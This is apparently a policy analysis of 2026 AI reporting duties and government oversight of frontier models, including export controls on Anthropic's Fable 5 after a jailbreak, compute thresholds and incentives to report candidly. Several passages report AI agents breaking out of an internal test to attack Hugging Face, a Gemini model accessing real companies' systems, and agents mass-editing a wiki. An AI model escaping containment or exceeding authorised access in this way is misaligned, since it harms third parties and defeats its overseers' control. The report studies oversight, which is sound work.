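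If those results are right, officials could learn little from Amazon's finding about whether Fable was unusually dangerous, because the technique apparently gave users nothing they couldn't get from weaker models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but CAISI could have checked it. CAISI is not publicly known to have done so before the order, and officials gave Anthropic only 90 minutes to withdraw the models.

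Officials may have had other information. The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic's Fable 5* relays a Semafor report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. This is weak evidence because The Executive Brief is a minor site and the basis for the suspicion is unclear.

### How the ban ended

Testing seems to have contributed more to lifting the controls than to imposing them. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said it blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, CAISI's view of the old safeguards supports Anthropic's complaint that the ban was an overreaction.

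The government approved Mythos 5 for some American organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Lutnick wrote that BIS had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the models (News Anyway, *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks*, 2026). He also said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced*, 2026).

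These statements show that officials reviewed technical evidence before changing their decision, but not how much it influenced them. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Officials might have lifted the controls in return for those promises even if the new classifier had made little difference.

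### The delay to GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month when it released a limited preview on June 26. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos*, citing The Information, reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to stagger the release. Quartz (2026) reported that Lutnick met Sam Altman that week to check that agencies had examined the model and signed off on it.

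Only about 20 government-approved companies could use the preview. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not expected such tight limits. Curi reported that CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On July 7, OpenAI announced that everyone would get access two days later.

OpenAI says it limited the preview at the government's request, so there is little doubt that this request caused the delay. The government's reason is less certain, but an unnamed source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model's capabilities resembled those of Mythos 5. OpenAI said its most powerful version, GPT-5.6 Sol, was better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at reliably carrying out complete attacks.

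A White House official denied that the government had cleared the wide release, saying "No such permission is required or granted." That is consistent with Trump's order, which does not authorise mandatory licensing. But two weeks before the preview, the administration had imposed export controls on Anthropic after the company declined to withdraw a model voluntarily, so OpenAI had good reason to treat a request as more than advice.

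According to OpenAI, officials supported a wide release unless the additional tests raised concerns. If so, the tests mattered, because a bad result could have prolonged the delay. Without the results, outsiders cannot tell whether the model passed easily or whether officials had already decided to let the launch go ahead.

Two days after the wide release, agents running partly on GPT-5.6 Sol broke out of an internal OpenAI test and attacked Hugging Face. Even a perfect measurement of the model's hacking ability would not have shown CAISI how well OpenAI isolated its own experiments.

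### What testers and forms can find out

The table compares the two sources at their best, with a well-written reporting duty and a cooperative developer.

| What officials want to know | Company report | Government test |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do without safeguards | The company's own results | Direct measurements |
| How it compares with competitors' unreleased models | Little, since the company cannot test them | The same test on each model |
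| Which customers have access | A complete list | Nothing |
| Whether the company isolates its experiments securely | A description of its controls | Little, unless testers also inspect the company's systems |
| Which incidents have already happened | An account of those the company noticed | Nothing |

Testers have an advantage when officials do not know in advance what to ask. A company could truthfully report that a safeguard blocks a technique 99% of the time. But if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. A tester can keep trying and see what the successful attempts produce. Anthropic says the few answers that get through in Fable's case are not detailed enough to help an attacker, and a tester can check that claim.

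Testing before release also has a serious weakness, because it depends on the developer's willingness to provide the model. The five companies with announced CAISI agreements do not include Meta or any Chinese developer. Officials can test models from Meta and Chinese developers once the models are public, but by then it is too late to delay the release.

Another government can also interrupt access. BetaKit's *Canadians can once again access Anthropic's Fable after US lifts ban* reports that Canada's cybersecurity agency had gained access to Mythos just over a week before the American ban. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to American organisations first, and BetaKit could not establish whether Canadian ones had regained access.

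Governments may also hesitate to upset a company whose help they want. The UK government's memorandum with Google DeepMind covers both work on AI security and priority access for British scientists to the company's research tools. A minister who published a damaging evaluation could put that relationship at risk. No such conflict is publicly known, but a regulator with a legal right to the information would depend less on the company's goodwill.

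Anthropic's cooperation did not protect it, although critics might expect voluntary testing to favour cooperative companies. It had told the government about its customers and launch plans, and had let officials test its safeguards. Some of what it disclosed increased officials' distrust, since the Post reported that the growing customer list had damaged relations with the security agencies. Other companies might conclude that they should disclose less. The pressure on OpenAI later that month weakened the case for doing so, because it suggested that officials would restrict any model they considered as capable as Mythos.

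A mandatory duty would prevent companies from choosing to disclose less, but the access described here did not depend on one. Biden's order, which required companies to report their red-team results, was in force when CAISI's first agreements began and may have encouraged companies to sign. But the agreements continued after Trump revoked the order, and CAISI then expanded them. California's law also would not have required Anthropic to report Amazon's jailbreak, because the jailbreak had caused no known injury and did not involve a model deceiving its developer.

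The government's power to disrupt a launch probably did more to secure access in 2026. One person familiar with the Fable order described it to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime", and Anthropic made its broadest promises of access after almost three weeks without its best models. Officials can obtain a lot through such pressure, but companies cannot know in advance what they must disclose or which result would stop a release. Both companies objected to this. OpenAI said the process should not become the long-term default, and Anthropic asked for strong regulation that would apply the same rules to every frontier developer.

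## What reporting duties achieved in environmental, financial and medical regulation

The American and European reporting duties for AI are too new to have long-run results, but governments have decades of experience with similar duties in other fields. Factories report the toxic chemicals they release, banks report suspicious transfers, and doctors and drug companies report side effects. Bank reports have led to criminal investigations and side-effect reports have led to drug withdrawals, though many reports in these systems have been inaccurate, missing or unread.

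### Factory emissions

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Factories that use more than a set amount of a listed chemical must tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) each year how much of it they released. The EPA publishes the figures for each plant. The inventory doesn't limit emissions, so it can reduce them only indirectly, for example if bad publicity embarrasses a company or managers are shocked by their own totals.

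Between 1988 and 2000, companies reported that their releases of chemicals that stayed on the reporting list throughout fell by nearly half. Disclosure can't account for all of that decline, because Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) offers better evidence that publicity helped. It found that the companies whose share prices fell most when the figures were first published later cut their emissions more than others in the same industry, although it measured those cuts using the companies' own reports.

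*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the air emissions that plants reported with the concentrations that EPA monitors measured. When plants reported large drops, the monitors did not always measure similar ones. Some companies may have reported falsely or changed how they estimated their emissions. Monitors also pick up pollution from traffic and from plants too small to report, so a mismatch doesn't prove false reporting.

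Marchi and Hamilton's second test used Benford's law, which says that in many large sets of numbers, about 30% start with 1 and fewer than 5% start with 9. People who invent figures rarely reproduce this pattern. Reported releases of lead and nitric acid, both heavily regulated, did not follow it.

Later tests found that the first digits in the inventory as a whole followed Benford's law, which is some evidence against widespread invention of figures. However, the tests would miss uniform underreporting, because the digits would still follow Benford's law if every plant reported exactly half its true emissions. Some of the reported fall in emissions was probably real, but these tests can't establish how much.

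The accuracy of reports can also change. In *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014) applied Benford's law to lead emissions reports. They used a change in regulation to test whether the reports had become more accurate, and concluded that they had.

### What investigators do with bank reports

American banks and other financial businesses send two main kinds of report to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). They must file a cash report whenever a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day. They must also file a suspicious activity report when they suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves a crime. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 21.5 million cash reports and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, or about 72,000 reports a day.

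Most suspicious activity reports that banks file seem to get no response from law enforcement. *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, collected 2017 data from 19 large banks. The banks reviewed about 16 million automated alerts and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports. Law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of these reports and an average of 0.44% of reports on large cash transactions. The institute is a trade group that wants lighter reporting duties, and the percentages come only from banks that recorded follow-ups. They also exclude cases where investigators read a report in FinCEN's database without contacting the bank.

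The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's portal to access about 5.4% of the 167 million cash reports filed in fiscal years 2014 to 2023. This is an imperfect measure of use because an investigator can download 5,000 reports without reading them, or read a summary on the search page without creating an access record. Some large agencies also search their own copies of the data.

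Investigators nevertheless rely on the reports. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) surveyed 5,257 staff at six federal agencies, and about 57% responded. It estimated that 72% of staff who conducted investigations had used bank reports in that work. This is compatible with the low access rate, because investigators can rely on the reports they look up even if most reports are never opened.

It is harder to establish whether the reports changed decisions. From its 2024 survey of 327 law enforcement agencies, GAO estimated that 91% considered cash reports important to their cases, but that 90% could have used suspicious activity reports instead and 64% would have worked about as efficiently with them. Under the strict definition of decision-relevant information, a cash report adds little if the investigator could easily have learned the same thing elsewhere.

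Reports can be used in far more investigations than they start. According to FinCEN, 88.6% of the cases that IRS criminal investigators opened in 2025 had at least one bank report about the main subject, but only 11.7% of their investigations began with a report. About nine in ten of those investigations began with a suspicious activity report. Cash reports led to about 35 new cases a year from 2020 to 2022, though businesses filed 20.6 million in 2022 alone. Most other agencies don't track outcomes, so nobody knows how many cases the reports have led to overall.

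FinCEN also runs a much smaller programme that helps fraud victims recover stolen money. In 2025 it handled 392 referrals involving $362.6 million, and its foreign partners froze about half of that money. Each referral identifies a particular theft and reaches someone who can freeze the funds before the thief moves them. These cases start with a known victim, so they are not entirely comparable with routine bank reports, but they illustrate the value of getting information quickly to someone with the power to act on it.

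FinCEN's register of company owners was less successful. FinCEN began collecting data in early 2024 and gave six federal law enforcement agencies access in a pilot. GAO found that their searches fell sharply in October 2024 and generally stayed low through March 2026. Three agencies left the pilot. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted about 99% of the companies that had been required to report. FinCEN blamed the low use on lawsuits, programme changes and the exemption, so the pilot was not a fair test of the register, but it still shows how easily a government can build a register before it has steady users.

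### How penalties can produce too many reports

Banks risk large fines if they fail to report suspicious activity, but not if they report an innocent customer. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) models how this imbalance can make reports useless. In the model, the bank pays to monitor transfers and to file each report. The police can see whether the bank reported a transfer, but not how suspicious the bank considered it. They fine the bank if they uncover money laundering that it did not report.

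Here is an example with invented numbers. Out of 1,000 transfers, 100 launder money. The bank's monitoring flags 90 of these, but also 90 of the 900 innocent transfers. If the bank reports only the 180 flagged transfers, half of its reports are correct. The police have the resources to investigate 164 transfers, so they look into 82% of the reported ones and 2% of the rest. They uncover about 74 laundering cases.

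Suppose that filing a report costs the bank $50 and the fine for a missed case is $100,000. Only 10 of the 820 unflagged transfers launder money, and the police would uncover 2% of those. The expected fine for not reporting an unflagged transfer is therefore

(10 / 820) × 0.02 × $100,000 ≈ $24.

That is less than the cost of a report, so the bank doesn't file one. If the fine rises to $500,000, the expected fine rises to about $122, and the bank saves money by reporting every transfer. The bank makes this switch when the fine reaches $205,000. The police then have 1,000 identical reports and no way to tell which transfers the bank really suspected. They can only choose 164 at random, and they uncover about 16 cases.

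A very low fine also fails. If monitoring costs $9 per transfer, a bank facing a $1,000 fine would rather risk the fine than monitor anything.

| Fine for a missed case | What the bank does | Reports | Laundering cases uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Does not monitor | 0 | About 16 |
| $100,000 | Reports flagged transfers | 180 | About 74 |
| $500,000 | Reports everything | 1,000 | About 16 |

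Takáts recommends lower fines or a fee for each report. In this example, a $50 fee would double the cost of filing, and the bank would report everything only once the fine exceeded $410,000.

He found some support for the model in American data. Fines rose sharply from the mid-1990s, and the annual growth in banks' suspicious activity reports more than doubled after 2001. But money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, while estimates of the amount laundered stayed roughly constant. FinCEN warned that banks were filing reports to protect themselves, whether or not the activity was suspicious. Prosecutors' priorities may also have changed, so this is only weak evidence that excess reporting caused the decline in prosecutions.

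Evidence from Italy, however, suggests that more enforcement need not make reports worse. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared changes in reporting after on-site inspections with changes at other banks. Inspected banks filed more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. An inspector can examine how a bank decides what to report, whereas a fine for a missed case mainly encourages banks to file more.

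### Cash just below the threshold

Some customers split large amounts of cash into deposits below $10,000 to avoid a report. This practice, called structuring, is itself illegal. According to GAO, financial institutions reported more than 900,000 suspected cases in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023. Some of these customers may have had innocent reasons, and the number of cases that banks missed is unknown.

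The threshold can still help investigators when criminals try to avoid it. Officials told GAO that structuring makes criminals easier to catch, because a series of deposits just under $10,000 looks suspicious. Investigators accessed reports about structuring more than 450,000 times a year from 2019 to 2022. Banks can spot structuring because they must add up a customer's transactions over a day and watch for patterns over longer periods. A rule that considered each deposit separately would be much easier to evade.

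A fixed dollar threshold also captures more ordinary activity over time. The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold for cash reports in 1972 and has never raised it for inflation. If it had, the threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and banks would have filed at least 90% fewer cash reports each year since 2014.

Raising the threshold for cash reports now could remove some useful ones. In nearly half the cases that tax investigators opened in 2025, the main subject had a cash report for less than $20,000, according to Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations*. However, investigators may have found many of those reports only after they suspected the person.

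### Drug side effects

Drug regulators, unlike FinCEN, usually receive too few reports. In *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies that compared the reactions doctors and others reported with those researchers found through more intensive searches. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported. A 2009 review found a strong link between under-reporting and health professionals' knowledge and attitudes, and García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023) updated that review in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*.

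Such incomplete reports can't show how common a side effect is, but they have led officials to act. In July 1999, American health officials suspended their recommendation of RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach virus, after 15 reports of infants with a dangerous bowel obstruction. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses. Most of the infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose, and earlier trials had hinted at the problem. Officials could reverse the suspension if the vaccine proved safe. Further studies supported the link, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine that October.

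Regulators can also use reports to compare similar drugs. Bayer withdrew cerivastatin, a cholesterol drug, in August 2001, after American regulators received reports of 31 deaths from severe muscle breakdown. Bayer had added a warning in 1999 against combining the drug with another cholesterol medicine. Other drugs of the same type can cause the condition, but regulators received reports of deaths much more often for cerivastatin.

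Under-reporting matters less when regulators compare similar drugs. Suppose one drug kills 50 in every million users and another kills 5, and doctors report 6% of the deaths from each. Regulators would receive 3 reports per million users for the first drug and 0.3 for the second. Both numbers are far too low, but the ratio is still ten to one. The comparison becomes misleading if doctors report deaths from one drug more readily, for instance because it has been in the news.

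### Which lessons apply to AI

Factory emissions reporting most resembles AI reporting, because the company reports on its own conduct. A bank mostly reports on its customers, so it has less to lose from filing too often. An AI developer may have to report evidence against itself, and the state definitions of an incident are narrow, so state agencies are more likely to receive too few incident reports than too many. Higher penalties could help, but only if officials have another way to discover incidents. Fining banks for failing to report money laundering, for example, would have no effect if the police never uncovered the laundering.

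Emissions reporting also shows the value of measurements that the company does not control. Government tests can provide a similar check on a company's claims about its model's abilities.

Far fewer companies would report under AI rules than under these older systems. The US Commerce Department expected at most 15 companies to exceed its thresholds, so officials could read every one of their filings rather than search a database of millions of reports. But they could not rely on the same statistical checks, because Benford's law tests need many figures and comparisons like the one with cerivastatin need similar products with many users. To verify the reports, officials would have to inspect company records.

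AI models also change quickly. Cerivastatin remained the same compound for its four years on sale, so each report added to the evidence about one product. A developer may retrain or replace a model within months, and a report may then describe a system that nobody uses. Reports about a company's practices, such as how it isolates its tests, should stay useful longer than reports about a particular model.

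AI has no settled measure of harm. Neighbours and investors can compare two factories by the weight of lead each releases. OpenAI counted more than 80 losses of control and Anthropic disclosed three breaches, but the companies were counting different things. Until regulators define a common unit, such as one unauthorised entry into someone else's system, a developer that looks hard for incidents may appear more dangerous than one that doesn't look.

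## Which reported facts could trigger a government decision

AI reporting laws require companies to report facts ranging from the size of a training run to the names of their owners, but few of these facts lead directly to a decision. The table shows the strongest steps officials could lawfully take in response to each. The duties in New York and Illinois start on January 1, 2027. Confidential filings may have influenced decisions that are not public.

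| Reported fact | Laws that collect it | What officials could lawfully do | Known decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | EU AI Act; Biden's order, until January 2025 | EU: place the model in the strictest class | None known to rest on a notification |
| Dangerous-capability results | EU code; California, New York and Illinois, in summary; Biden's order | EU: test the model, order the company to reduce the risk, or restrict the model. States: sue if the company misled the public or broke its framework | None from a required report. US officials delayed GPT-5.6 after voluntary briefings and tests |
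| State of safeguards | China's registration rules; EU code; the three states | China: refuse registration. EU: order stronger safeguards. States: sue over a broken promise | Chinese officials hold back chatbots that answer badly, mostly after testing them. The US order on Fable 5 followed a warning from Amazon |
| Security of model weights | EU code; the three states, in frameworks; Biden's order | EU: order better protection. States: sue over a broken promise | None beyond the AI Office's questions of August 2026 |
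| Internal use, including automated AI research | California and New York, in quarterly summaries | Investigate, and sue if the company broke its framework | None from a summary. California's lawsuit cites reports that OpenAI published |
| Incidents | EU AI Act; the three states; China | EU: same powers as for capability results. States: investigate and sue | The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions |
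| Ownership | New York | Penalise a false or missing statement | None, because the duty has not started |

The clearest cases of officials taking action involve weak safeguards and incidents, which they often learned about from someone other than the developer. An incident takes less technical judgment to interpret than a test score, because something has already gone wrong.

Capability results are harder to act on alone, because an official also needs to know about the model's safeguards. A model that can hack well but has reliable safeguards may need less urgent attention than a weaker model with none.

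Ownership matters mainly to authorities other than New York's office, which could only refer a concern about an owner to them. A federal committee reviews some foreign investments in American technology companies, and the president can block them.

### Why legislators chose training compute

Most of these laws use compute to determine which developers and models they cover, so compute affects every other row of the table except the Chinese entries. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) traces this approach to papers from 2023 and 2024, including *Frontier AI Regulation* and Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds*.

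Companies can estimate compute early, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* gives two other practical reasons for using it as a trigger. There are fairly authoritative methods for measuring it, and outsiders may be able to verify it, because a large training run occupies a data centre whose operator can see how much compute the company is using. Outsiders could not check for a dangerous test result in this way.

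Compute also gives some indication of what a model can do, because researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between a model's performance and the compute and data used to train it. A high compute threshold exempts most of the industry, since only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and each does so only once or twice a year, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation*.

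### What makes compute a poor measure of danger

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Suppose the compute needed for a particular dangerous ability falls by two-thirds every year. A model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 3.3 × 10^25 next year, 1.1 × 10^25 the year after, and 3.7 × 10^24 in the third year. By then, an equally dangerous model would fall below even the EU's threshold.

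*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mentions "effective compute", a measure that adjusts for better algorithms. A threshold based on it would stay useful for longer, but it would lose much of the simplicity that made compute attractive, because officials and companies would have to agree on how much the algorithms had improved.

Fixed thresholds also cover more models as companies buy more chips. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 operations and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. Many of these will be well behind the frontier by then. A fixed threshold can therefore come to cover many ordinary models while missing dangerous ones that needed less compute to train.

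OpenAI's GPT-5 is the best-known case of a more capable model that probably took less compute to train. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor, though the exact amounts are uncertain. Earlier generations of GPT had each used about 100 times as much as the last. If GPT-5 had continued the trend, it would have needed about 10^27 operations for its initial training alone, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

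The explanation lies in how companies divide compute between pre-training, which first trains a model on a huge body of data, and post-training, which then refines it for particular kinds of task. Until 2024, most language models used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. New techniques for training models to reason through problems then made post-training much more productive. In an illustration by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. With the new techniques, a model could match its performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training, reducing the total from $202 million to $22 million.

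An official who ranked OpenAI's models by training compute in 2025 would therefore have focused most on the older model, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding. A threshold is less sensitive to such differences than a ranking, because both models could exceed it, but its level matters. Epoch AI found that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times as much compute as GPT-4 did. If GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a common outside estimate, those models would have exceeded the EU's threshold but not the American threshold of 10^26.

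Epoch AI's comparison of GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 covers only the final training run. The total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. An accurate notification about a single training run could therefore still leave out most of a company's research. Epoch AI also predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5, so GPT-5 may have been a temporary exception to the trend of rising training compute.

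Training-compute thresholds also do not count the compute that a developer or customer uses after training. A model often performs better if it can work on a problem for longer or make many attempts, so the same model could fail at a difficult cyberattack with $10 of computing time and succeed with $10,000. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the existing compute thresholds and found that every regime bases its duties on training compute and none on compute used to run the model. To learn about this risk, an official would have to ask for test results at several levels of spending.

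Officials also cannot tell from compute how widely a company distributes its model, as the California report points out. *The Closing Window* (2026) adds that training thresholds work only if advanced models need large, monitored computing clusters and models below the threshold remain safe. If developers learn to train dangerous models across many small clusters, officials may not detect the training.

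### Compute as a filter

Supporters of compute thresholds mostly accept these weaknesses, but argue that officials should use compute to choose which models to examine and then rely on other evidence to decide what to do about them. The California report concludes that the thresholds may work best as a cheap initial filter. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) likewise describes them as an imprecise way to preselect models for capability tests, reporting and incident monitoring.

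Suppose companies train 1,000 models in a year, and 10 of them are dangerous. Fifty models exceed a threshold, including 8 of the dangerous ones. An agency with time to test 50 models would test 8 dangerous ones if it used the threshold, but on average only one every two years if it chose at random. The threshold is therefore very useful for deciding which models to test, but banning every model above it would ban 42 harmless ones.

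This reply is convincing as long as crossing the threshold leads only to questions and tests, but it does not address the two dangerous models the filter missed. The EU partly solves this problem by letting the Commission place a model in the strictest class even if it falls below the threshold. California's statute fixes the threshold, so officials there would have to ask the Legislature to change it.

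### What a usable trigger needs

A reported fact will reliably trigger a decision only if the law states a threshold, requires the report while officials can still act, names who decides, and gives that person the legal power to do so.

China's registration system comes closest to tying reported facts to a government decision. Developers apply before launch, the tests have numerical pass marks, and the regulator can refuse an application. However, the known tests mostly concern forbidden content.

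The American order against Fable 5 had a clear decision-maker, Commerce Secretary Lutnick, and a disputed legal basis, but no published threshold. In a statement quoted in La Nouvelle Tribune's *Fable 5 et Mythos 5 suspendus* (2026), Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to the whole industry would in effect end new releases by the leading developers. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but other companies could not tell from the order which flaws would lead to a similar one.

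The EU has broad powers and a named decision-maker, but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the AI Act does not make entirely clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. A Commission spokesman said OpenAI had filed no formal report on a security incident known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Because the threshold is unclear, the office cannot easily treat the missing report as a violation.

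Sometimes a law requires developers to report an important fact but gives nobody the power to act on it. According to the California State Assembly, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required developers to disclose whether they could shut down their models, but not to have that ability. An official who learned that a company had no way to shut down a model could not have used that provision to make the company add one.

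### When an internal model crosses a company's own threshold

A hypothetical large developer is based in San Francisco, sells models in Europe and has signed the EU's code. In its framework, it treats a model as high-risk if the model can break into well-defended networks without human help. It promises to let staff use such a model only under close monitoring. On February 10, 2027, the company finds that a model it uses only internally has crossed this threshold. It reports the finding in its quarterly summary, which reaches Cal OES on April 1, 50 days later.

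An official in Sacramento could compare the summary with the company's public framework. If the company has introduced the promised monitoring, it has probably complied with SB 53. Crossing the threshold is not in itself a critical safety incident, because the model has not hurt anyone or deceived its developer. The official could ask to see the test results, but the company only has to report a summary. SB 53 would not let the official stop the company from using the model.

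If the summary shows that the company has not introduced the monitoring, the attorney general could sue for up to $1 million for the violation. Cal OES would first have to alert the attorney general, and SB 53 does not expressly authorise it to do so for these summaries. The attorney general could also demand documents, or ask a court to order changes under the older laws he used against OpenAI. But that lawsuit followed an attack, and a judge might be reluctant to restrict a model that has not harmed anyone.

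The summary might not mention the finding if the threshold concerned automated AI research. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of weapons, serious crimes and loss of control. A company could argue that a model that speeds up the company's research poses no such risk, even if the research soon leads to a much more dangerous model.

Officials in Brussels would not automatically receive the summary. If the model took more than 10^25 operations to train, they should already know from the company's notification that it exists, and could ask about it. Whether the company must answer depends on whether the AI Act covers a model the company has never put on the market.

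*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum for Apollo Research, sets out four readings of Article 2 under which the Act would apply to internal models, and examines objections, including the exemption for scientific research and development. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier has said the law applies from the testing phase if a company loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. Four members of the European Parliament, including the Act's lead negotiator, Brando Benifei, say current rules do not cover research, testing or development (The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*). In this example the company still controls its model, so even Regnier's argument would not clearly bring the model under the Act.

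The AI Office would have a much stronger case if the internal model were an improved version of one already on sale in Europe. The code would require the company to update its model report once the model's capabilities had changed materially. Officials could then request more information, test the model, and order the company to reduce the risk if they had serious and substantiated concerns. This could take a long time. The New Indian Express reports that the EU took months to test Anthropic's Mythos after the American export controls.

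The warning would therefore go to the California agency, which could not restrict the model, and not necessarily to the European office, which might be able to.

### Proposals to set the consequences in advance

California's November 2026 recommendations would set clearer consequences for some reported facts. State officials could order a shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans would lose control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays an Anadolu Agency report. Courts would review the order afterwards. In the example above, the test result alone would probably not justify such an order, but it could justify a closer look at the monitoring.

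The recommendations would also require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. If the state gained the proposed power to limit recursive self-improvement, an official could more easily compare this amount with a limit than judge how much a model speeds up research. But computing power would again be only a proxy, since a company might automate a lot of research with little of it.

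Other proposals would let the government act earlier or more broadly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* describes a system in which developers would have to submit to oversight to train potentially risky frontier models, and possibly to get the latest chips. A proposed California initiative would create an independent AI Safety Commission with authority to regulate frontier AI, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office.

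A modest rule could build on the promises companies already make. If an internal model crossed a threshold in the company's framework, the law could give an outside evaluator 14 days to check whether the promised safeguards were in place. The company would have to limit its staff's use of the model only if the safeguards were missing. This would give officials an option between doing nothing and ordering a shutdown.

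Compute forecasts support the objection that any threshold written into law will soon be out of date. A legislature could let an agency revise the threshold, or define it as a fraction of the largest known training run. The second approach keeps the number of covered models more manageable, but it would end scrutiny of a model merely because larger ones had appeared.

Capability thresholds depend on tests that can be inconclusive. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. A company that writes its own threshold can also set it so high that no model will reach it soon. These are good reasons to have an agency approve the thresholds and to make the first consequence mild, so that a wrong result does little harm, but weaker reasons to have no threshold at all. Without one, officials would have to invent a threshold during a crisis,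 as they apparently did with Fable 5.

### Whether consequences make companies less candid

A company has less reason to report a bad result honestly if it knows the result will stop its work. Suppose reporting a result would lead to a pause costing €200 million, and the fine for concealing it is €600 million, the EU maximum for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. A company that cared only about money would report the result if the chance of discovery exceeded one in three. If it faced only SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation, it would conceal the result even if the state were certain to find out.

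A company loses less by reporting honestly when the consequences are milder. If the report led only to limits on some internal uses, costing the company €30 million, a 5% chance of discovery would be enough for the EU fine to make it report. Audits and whistleblower protection would help by raising the chance of discovery.

Events in 2026 offer some evidence that investigations alone do not stop companies from disclosing incidents. California's investigation of OpenAI was public by early September. Later that month, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had interacted unexpectedly with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents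 involving its AI models*).

Outsiders cannot count the incidents that companies kept secret, and companies may disclose a case because they expect someone else to reveal it. Four cybersecurity researchers published an investigation of the DseWiki incident that attributed 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems. OpenAI sent the Commission a report, but a spokesman would not say when it arrived, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026), so it is unclear whether the company reported the incident before or after the researchers made it public. California's lawsuit in November was also harsher than an investigation, and companies may respond to it differently.

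A company can avoid both the consequence and the fine for concealment by not running the test. To prevent this, the law would have to specify which tests a company must run and when, or have someone else run them. Under California's recommendations, licensed outside organisations would assess models throughout development and send the state their unredacted findings.

Those organisations might also hold back. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so they can keep working with them. The recommendations suggest that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself, according to CalMatters, which would weaken that pressure.

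Governments can also reward companies for informative tests by letting good results speed up a release or lift a restriction. Companies then have a reason to run the tests and share the details. Anthropic had such a reason in June 2026, when officials would not lift the export controls on Fable 5 until the company convinced them that its new safeguards worked.

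## Accuracy of self-reported data and gaming of thresholds

A company can report a wrong figure without trying to hide anything. This is true even of training compute, which ought to be one of the easier facts to report because a company knows which chips it used and for how long. The total depends on how the company estimates it and which parts of a model's development it counts.

### Estimating training compute

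In its guidelines for developers of general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) gives the usual formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

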